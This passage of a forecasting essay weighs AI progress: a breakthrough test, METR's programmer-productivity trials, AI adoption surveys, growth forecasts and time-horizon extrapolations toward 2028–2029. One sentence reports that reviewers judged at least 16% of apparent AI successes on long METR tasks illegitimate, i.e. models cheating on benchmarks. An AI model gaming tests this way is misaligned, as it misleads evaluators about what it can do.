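The proof is much weaker evidence of reliability. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, 10,000 independent attempts have a chance of 1 − 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or more than 99.99%, of producing at least one success, which a perfect checker would find. Without a checker, somebody who picks one answer at random has a 0.1% chance of getting a correct one. OpenAI's agents did more than make independent guesses, but they worked in a field where a computer can check whether a result is correct, and most office work has no equivalent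 check. Marcus could add that Lean is a rule-based program of the kind he wanted to combine with neural networks.

Continual learning and skill in the physical world also have not advanced. The proof was a demonstration, not yet practical AI, and it took millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to Understanding AI. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster called it mathematics' equivalent of Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, but Deep Blue won without general intelligence.

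### A test to write down beforehand

Anyone who says that a goal needs a breakthrough can make the claim testable by writing down four things:

1. **The task**, including how often the system must succeed and at what cost, and who will judge it.
2. **The existing methods**, as a dated list of complete published recipes. Listing only ingredients is too generous, because nearly every new method uses old ones.
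3. **The trend**, as the score those methods should reach each year as compute and data grow, with a margin of error.
4. **A deadline.** If the listed methods do the task by then, the claim was wrong.

When a system succeeds, whether it took a breakthrough depends on whether progress went clearly above the trend and whether the system needed a method that was not on the list. Researchers can check the second by removing that method and training the system again.

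| | Progress within the expected range | Progress clearly above it |
|---|---|---|
| **Only listed methods** | scaling was enough | the trend forecast was wrong |
| **A new method was necessary** | ordinary algorithmic progress | a breakthrough |

By this test, reasoning models were probably a breakthrough, because they more than doubled the rate of progress and no complete recipe for them was public in mid-2024. But the test can miss inventions whose benefits come late. The transformer saved only a modest amount of compute at small scale, so a fair judge would repeat the comparison as compute budgets grow. The LEAP experts who spoke of conceptual breakthroughs had a clear task and several dates but no list of methods, so the proof cannot show whether those who asked for new architectures were wrong.

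In December 2026, a skeptic about continual learning could make a better prediction. The task might be to handle a company's customer accounts for six months, without retraining by engineers, and finish with as few errors as a new employee who started on the same day. The list of existing methods would include every training recipe public at that date, and the trend in performance would come from the error rates of 2026 models after one week and six months. If a system built only from those recipes passed by the end of 2029, the skeptic would be wrong.

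## 2025–2026: How far capability has become everyday use

A model that does well on programming tests does not necessarily help a programmer finish sooner. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Their trial for METR, the research organization that measures time horizons, involved 16 experienced programmers doing their ordinary work on large *open-source* projects, whose code anyone may read and offer to improve. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for an average of five years.

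### METR's trial of experienced programmers

The trial worked like this:

1. Each programmer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix.
2. For each task, the programmer predicted how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. A random draw then decided whether the programmer could use AI for that task.
4. The programmer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and reported the time it took. METR paid $150 an hour.

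Random assignment matters because programmers who choose for themselves tend to use AI where they expect it to help. The programmers in the study completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, 136 of them with AI allowed. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of the time. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result.

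For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the answers come to:

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast before the work | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The programmers believed that AI had shortened every 100 minutes of work by 20 minutes, but it had lengthened it by 19. The margin of error for the time taken with AI runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so the true slowdown may have been slight, though even 102 minutes is far longer than anyone expected.

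The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take long, but they misjudged the effect of AI. METR (2025) considered this a much more robust lesson from the trial than the slowdown itself.

Screen recordings and interviews suggest some causes of the slowdown. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where they needed less help and the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. Becker and colleagues therefore warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, programmers with AI were 56% faster, but their task was to build a very simple web server, and the model's training data probably included many of those.

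### Why the second trial gave no clear answer

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. By February 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). The returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), but both ranges include no effect.

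The larger problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one programmer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the other seven, so it saves 1.5 hours out of ten, or 15%. If the programmer submits only those seven to the trial, the result shows no saving. This selection effect grows as AI improves, because people become less willing to work without AI.

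Agents also made tasks harder to time, because a programmer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting can't easily say how long either took.

METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, starts from an overall speedup of 6% and estimates speedups from 5% to 25%, using assumptions that deliberately favor high figures. The returning programmers' result did move in the direction the 2025 forecasters had expected.

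METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, though the project hardly needed one.

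Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the questions. It could see finished work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

When AI helps a programmer produce more, it can also create work for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but code review time, bugs per developer and failures per change had all grown several times faster than output.

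### How many firms and workers use AI

Surveys of the wider economy give AI adoption figures from 2% to 86%, mainly because they measure different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three of the main surveys.

Accurate measures of AI use can differ widely depending on what they count. In a hypothetical economy, 99 firms have 10 employees each and one firm has 990. Only the large firm uses AI, and a third of its staff use it themselves. Then 1% of firms use AI, 50% of workers are employed by a firm that uses it, and 17% of workers use it. American employment is also concentrated in large firms. About 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees, but more than half of all employees work for firms with at least 250, which are also the most likely to use AI.

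| What the figure counts in the United States | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% (November 2025) |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45.2% (May 2026) |
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | about 23% (October 2026) |
| Work hours that involve generative AI | 6.3% (May 2026) |
| Work hours that generative AI saves | 2.2% (May 2026) |

Both people who think AI has already arrived and skeptics can cite this table, the former using the top rows and the latter the bottom. The first figure comes from Allen's note. The May figures come from a tracker that economists run with a national survey, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*.

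A U.S. Census Bureau survey, reported in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), found that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) charts later results by firm size. In October, AI use ranged from 21.1% of firms with five to nine employees to 40.7% of those with 250 or more. Weighting each group by its number of firms gives about 23% overall.

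Longer comparisons are unreliable because the Census Bureau has changed the wording of its question. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 12% of the largest firms said yes that September. It then asked about use in "any of its business functions", and by February around 30% said yes. The later rise to 40.7% is better evidence of growth because the wording stayed the same. Since October 19, 2026, because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence", formerly known as AI.

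AI use is widespread but limited. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that workers used AI across many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers did. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms with AI use it in three or fewer parts of the business. Many people also use it only occasionally. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* cites Census data showing that about 55% of workers use AI on the job, while *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% use it at least once a week.

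In the euro area, the share of workers who use AI doubled in two years to 52%, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI use at work doubles in two years, ECB survey finds* (2026). The median user reports saving three hours a week, or 7.7% of working time. Only 48.8% of workers save time with AI, so the saving across all workers is about 3.8% (0.488 × 7.7%). People who use AI to write or fix code save almost eight hours, but they are only about 8% of workers.

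All these savings are people's own estimates, and METR's trial showed that people can believe they saved time when they lost it. An hour saved adds to output only if the worker or the employer finds a use for it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. It found that 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

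### Revenue and other company figures

AI revenue has grown much faster than AI use. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose almost fivefold in 2025, while the share of American workers using generative AI rose by less than a third in the year to November 2025. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that the share of work hours saved by generative AI rose from 1.6% in early 2025 to 2.2% a year later. If that share kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would reach 10% in 2031.

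These numbers can all be right. The companies sell to American employers, but also to consumers and to customers in other countries. A few heavy users, such as programmers running several agents, can also spend far more than an office worker who asks a chatbot to edit an email. Revenue is good evidence that customers expect AI to be worth the price, and it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. It is weaker evidence of results, since a firm can pay for a tool long before the tool raises output.

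Companies often survey people they already know. Goldman Sachs found that 86% of the small businesses that had been through its training program used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). That is more than three times the Census figure for small firms in the same month. Owners who sign up for such a program are probably more eager than most to try new tools. Only about 15% of the businesses Goldman surveyed had fully built AI into their core operations.

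AI companies also publish counts from their own chat logs, which record what people type but usually not their occupation. Bick and colleagues compared those counts with a survey that asked workers about their tasks. In OpenAI's data, more than 15% of chats involved editing documents, a task that official job descriptions assign to occupations with only 2.4% of workers. A lawyer who uses ChatGPT to polish a contract is doing legal work, but the log shows only editing. Chat logs are therefore a poor guide to which occupations have adopted AI. A company's record of its own work, such as Anthropic's figure for code written by Claude, also doesn't show what is typical elsewhere.

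### The argument that organizations set the pace

The gap between what AI can do and how much people use it fits an argument that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made in April 2025, in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but slowly. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the essay, divides the process into four stages:

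1. **Invention:** researchers find a new way to train models.
2. **Innovation:** companies build products with it.
3. **Adoption:** people and firms choose to use the products.
4. **Diffusion:** organizations change their procedures, and governments their laws, to suit.

Each stage depends on the one before, but developers also need lessons from real use to improve the earlier stages. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed every human chess player after three hours of training because it could learn by playing itself, whereas driverless cars had to learn on real roads.

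In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the case for much stronger AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. They had asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The Navier–Stokes proof falls in the easily verified group, since a computer could check it line by line.

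Their example of a bottleneck is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. If discovery takes three years and trials take seven, making discovery ten times as fast cuts the total from 10 years to 7.3. Making it a thousand times as fast saves only another 0.3 years. After that, a better model hardly helps unless drug testing also gets faster.

The survey by Bick and colleagues gives this view some support. Researchers have scored tasks by how much generative AI should be able to affect them, but the scores explain only 7% to 44% of the variation in actual use. Clerical workers use AI less than expected from their scores, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. People with a lot of freedom in their jobs use it more. If capability alone decided use, these differences should be small.

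In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), the text of a conference talk, Narayanan says the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself.

### Whether agents could skip the reorganization

The main reply is that an agent able to do a whole job would be more like a new employee than a new machine. Filling a vacancy usually changes a company much less than buying a tool, which requires the company to decide which steps of each job to give the tool, retrain staff and change how work passes between them. If an agent could take instructions by email, use the existing software and finish the work, a manager could treat it as a remote contractor. New companies could also start with agents and take customers from older ones that were slow to change.

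Kapoor and colleagues say many AI chief executives hold a stronger form of this view, in which superintelligence removes the bottlenecks altogether.

The reply is right about the cost of reorganizing, but it depends on agents that can do the whole job, and no model did so in Epoch AI's November 2026 test. A capable agent would still need access to the company's records, and someone would have to take responsibility for its mistakes, as hospitals and driverless-car operators have found.

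Somebody may also have to check the work. If an agent writes 20 reports an hour and a manager needs 15 minutes to review each one, the company gets four usable reports an hour per manager, however fast the agent becomes. Where software can do the checking, this limit mostly disappears, and agents could spread quickly without much reorganization. Work that needs a person's judgment would follow the slower path that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The Faros data suggest that human review still limits even programming to some extent.

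### Growth of about 4% in the rapid scenario

Karger and colleagues asked academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, which resembles the one in the expert panel's survey, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 and is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenario does not specify how many employers use it.

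| Forecast | Growth per year | Years for the economy to double |
|---|---|---|
| Typical official and private long-run forecast | 1.7% | 41 |
| Median in each group, all things considered | 2.5% | 28 |
| Economists, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 20 |
| Experts as a whole, if progress is rapid | about 4% | 18 |

Growth of 4% would be high for the United States, but it has happened before. In the rapid scenario, the experts also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that decline, or some 10 million jobs, to AI.

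The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, so doubts about AI's abilities don't explain such moderate forecasts. Economists mentioned slow adoption, an aging population, infrastructure shortages and the history of earlier technologies. Other researchers expect far more or far less growth. Karger and colleagues cite models in which growth keeps accelerating once AI automates both production and research, and an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term.

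The experts disagreed more about these economic effects than about the pace of AI. An invented example shows how the two kinds of disagreement affect a forecast. Suppose growth is 2% unless progress is rapid:

| Expert | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 4% | 2.2% |
| B | 50% | 4% | 3.0% |
| C | 30% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| D | 30% | 10% | 4.4% |

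A and B disagree sharply about AI, but their forecasts differ by only 0.8 points. The gap between C and D is more than two points, even though they agree about AI, because only one of them expects bottlenecks. Disagreements among real experts looked more like the one between C and D. If so, another famous proof or record test score would do little to narrow the gap between their economic forecasts, but evidence about how firms use capable agents might narrow it a lot.

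But the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, and many of the forecasts are for 2050. Two experts could both imagine rapid progress until 2030, after which one expects AI to level off and the other expects it to keep improving for twenty years. Their 2050 forecasts would differ because they disagree about the pace of AI, but the comparison would count this as a disagreement about economics.

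## December 2026: Weighing a new claim, with a worked example

On November 27, 2026, Dwarkesh Patel released a podcast discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to the introduction to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they disagree mainly about the chance of AIs "more competent than any human expert" before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%.

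Kokotajlo now forecasts for a living and Erdil builds AI systems, so the futurist again expects AI sooner than the engineer. But not every researcher is as doubtful as Erdil. Eleven days earlier, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the head of the Alignment Research Center gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. If the chance stayed at one in three each year, the cumulative chance would reach nearly 60% by the end of 2028.

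The gap between 20% and 50% is also smaller than it sounds, as both guests agreed. A probability of 20% is odds of one to four, and 50% is even odds. One piece of evidence that is four times as likely if superintelligence is coming by 2029 as if it isn't would raise Erdil's estimate from 20% to 50%.

### What Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about

Erdil traces the disagreement to the *software-only singularity*, a scenario in which the supply of computing power and human data stays roughly fixed, but better AIs use it more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better AIs. The loop continues through many factors of ten before it "fizzles out", and might deliver "10 years of progress in six months". Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10% to 20% chance of this over the next three years. That period ends in late 2029, almost a year after the deadline in Patel's introduction,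 so even the two versions of Erdil's forecast are not quite the same claim.

Kokotajlo's argument has three steps:

1. AI companies will fully automate AI research soon, which he calls "slightly more likely than not in 2027".
2. Progress will then speed up, probably by a lot.
3. The faster progress will remove today's limitations, such as the huge amount of data that models need, and produce AIs that learn quickly from all sorts of experience.

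All three have to happen before 2029. If they were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 80%, given the ones before it, for the probability of all three to reach 50% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

According to Patel's summary, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AIs that year to be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median for full automation is 2040, though he had argued on an earlier episode that AGI was three decades away.

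Erdil's predictions are fairly easy to check. A judge could pick 100 games at random and give the AI as many hours as a person needs. But success would be little evidence for one man's view over the other's, because Kokotajlo also expects machines that could do all this and much more. Full automation of AI research is the better test, since Kokotajlo thinks it will probably happen in 2027.

### A version that a judge could grade

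"More competent than any human expert" doesn't specify which experts, at what work, or who decides. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI more clearly, as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of reaching it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. People could still argue about whether an AI was "intelligent enough" for a job it wasn't yet doing.

Here is a narrower claim that a judge could grade:

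- **Task:** one AI system completes at least half of 50 new projects in software and AI research, each of which would take a skilled professional about 2,000 hours, or a year of work.
- **Judges:** independent specialists write the projects and the pass marks beforehand and keep them secret.
- **Deadline:** December 31, 2028.

An AI that surpassed every human expert should pass this test, but an AI could pass it and still be a poor surgeon or diplomat. The chance that an AI passes is therefore an upper limit on the chance that the original claim is true.

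A practical weakness of the test is that the judges would have to estimate how long the projects take, because nobody is likely to pay 50 professionals for a year just to time them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The narrower claim is about the length of task an AI can complete, which METR has measured for years. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that Kokotajlo's organization has called METR's benchmark the best available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs", so he at least should accept it as a starting point.

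METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security. It averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people took.
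4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has this form, where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

In May 2026 METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours. If the first figure was exactly 16 hours, *b* is about 0.84, and the model would succeed on 91% of one-hour tasks and 32% of 40-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about four minutes or less. This last estimate is rough, and METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one. But the estimate suggests that a model with a long time horizon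 can still be far from the reliability that practical AI requires.

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish faster. The "50%" is an average across tasks of that length, so an agent's success rate on any one of them can be much higher or lower. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

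METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Cheating adds to the uncertainty, because reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Removing 16% of the successes would lower a 50% success rate to 42% and shorten a 16-hour time horizon to about 11 hours.

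On November 20, 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. The calculation below starts from the May figures because they and the doubling times come from the same older set of tasks.

### From a time horizon to a date

As in Moravec's hardware forecasts, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings. Getting from 16 hours to 2,000 takes log<sub>2</sub>(2,000/16) = 7.0 doublings. Metavert gives METR's doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days, with a 95% range of 104 to 158. For the whole period since 2019, METR (2026) gives a slower rate of 196.5 days. Counting from May 8, 2026:

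| Target | Doublings | Every 104 days | Every 129 days | Every 158 days | Every 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours), 50% success | 3.4 | April 2027 | July 2027 | October 2027 | March 2028 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours), 50% success | 7.0 | May 2028 | October 2028 | May 2029 | February 2030 |
| One year of work, 80% success | 9.3 | January 2029 | August 2029 | May 2030 | May 2031 |

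At the recent rate, AI would meet the graded claim about two months before the deadline, but at the slower rate it would be more than a year late.

The calculation assumes that every doubling is equally hard, which Fithian (2026) disputes in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth since 2023 may have come from AI systems moving through that easier range.

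Growth doesn't seem to have slowed afterwards, though. The time horizon rose from the 2 hours and 17 minutes that METR published for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 16 hours in May 2026. That is 2.8 doublings in 275 days, or one every 98 days. This compares only two models, and the 16-hour figure is rough.

### Adding the chance that AI needs a new insight

The dates above assume that existing methods are enough. Someone who isn't sure can combine two cases. If *q* is the probability that the goal needs a new insight, then:

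*P* = (1 − *q*) × *P*(trend) + *q* × *P*(insight arrives in time)

*P*(trend) is the chance of meeting the deadline if no insight is needed. The deadline is 968 days after May 8, 2026, so seven doublings fit if each takes no more than 138 days. If METR's error range follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of doublings that fast is about 76%. But the range covers only error in fitting the past trend. Giving a one-in-three chance to the slower rate, which would miss the deadline, lowers *P*(trend) to about 50%.

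For the other case, suppose the insight has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. That fits a median wait of about six years, which is close to what some skeptics now expect and far shorter than McCarthy's range would suggest. The trend would also have to reach the target, so the chance of both is 0.20 × 0.50 = 10%.

These inputs are illustrative. For someone who doubts that AI needs an insight (*q* = 20%) and someone who thinks it probably does (*q* = 60%), they give:

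0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 42%

0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 26%

Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | *q* = 20% | *q* = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 26% |
| The insight has a 50% chance of arriving, not 20% | 45% | 35% |
| The recent growth rate is certain to continue | 64% | 40% |
| The slower growth rate is certain to return | under 1% | under 1% |
| One-month projects instead of one-year projects | 84% | 52% |
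| 80% success instead of 50% | about 1% | about 1% |

The definition of the task changes the answer most, followed by the growth rate. Without changing any belief about AI, a forecaster with a *q* of 20% could announce a chance of 84% or 1%, depending on the length of the projects and the success rate. Tripling *q*, the number that matters to people who argue about breakthroughs, lowers the answer by only 16 points.

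A high *q* is also compatible with an early date. Patel says he has argued for a year and a half that models are less useful because of the learning abilities they lack, yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he expects superintelligence by 2030.

### If AI speeds up its own research

Kokotajlo and Erdil mainly disagree about whether each doubling will take less time than the one before, which the formula leaves out. Suppose the first takes 129 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Seven doublings then take 673 days instead of 903, and AI reaches year-long projects in March 2028. If each takes 10% more time instead, perhaps because chips or money run short, the date is September 2029.

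With the 10% reduction, the arithmetic produces infinitely many doublings by November 2029. That can't happen, so the speedup has to end at some point. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how far it would go before it ends.

The best public evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on November 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on the company's own index, Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% range: 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused it. It saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

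This supports Kokotajlo's view that AI can speed up AI research. It supports a software-only singularity less strongly, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing and its researchers mostly used the models as assistants. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress before the speedup may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

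In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Astral Codex Ten expresses less confidence, because nobody knows what happens when AI talent far exceeds the compute available to run its experiments. It predicts a worldwide compute bottleneck around 2028, when the last doublings before the deadline would be due.

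Halving the 129-day doubling time based on METR's study would count part of the speedup's effect twice, because the doubling time already includes models released during the speedup.

### Work unlike METR's tasks

METR's older tasks were self-contained and had clear instructions, and a computer could score the results. The people METR timed were new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

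In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found that AI's time horizons in other areas, including self-driving and general computer use, grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length. If AI's time horizon for some kind of work is a hundredth as long as for software, it is 6.6 doublings behind, or 2.3 years at 129 days per doubling. The delay would be longer if that horizon also grew more slowly.

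The November update included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good experiments is a large part of AI research, so the first result is evidence against Kokotajlo's date for automating it, though he has said it might take until 2028 or 2029.

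In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons on real work. He finds that the time horizon at OpenAI, at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, but the data cover what employees ask AI to do, which matters more for practical AI than a benchmark. If the slower growth continues, even the dates in the table's 196.5-day column may be too early for ordinary office work.

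### From capability to daily use

Even an AI that passed the test on time would not come into general use immediately. Astral Codex Ten defines the *diffusion gap* as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the gap will last less than three years and a 50% chance that it will last less than ten. It estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them, but notes that AI has spread faster so far.

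Suppose those figures also apply to the year-long software and research projects. With *q* at 20%, the chance that AI can do these projects by the end of 2028 and does half of such work within three years after that is 0.42 × 0.25, or about 10%. With *q* at 60%, it is about 7%. Both estimates leave out systems that become capable after 2028 and spread quickly.
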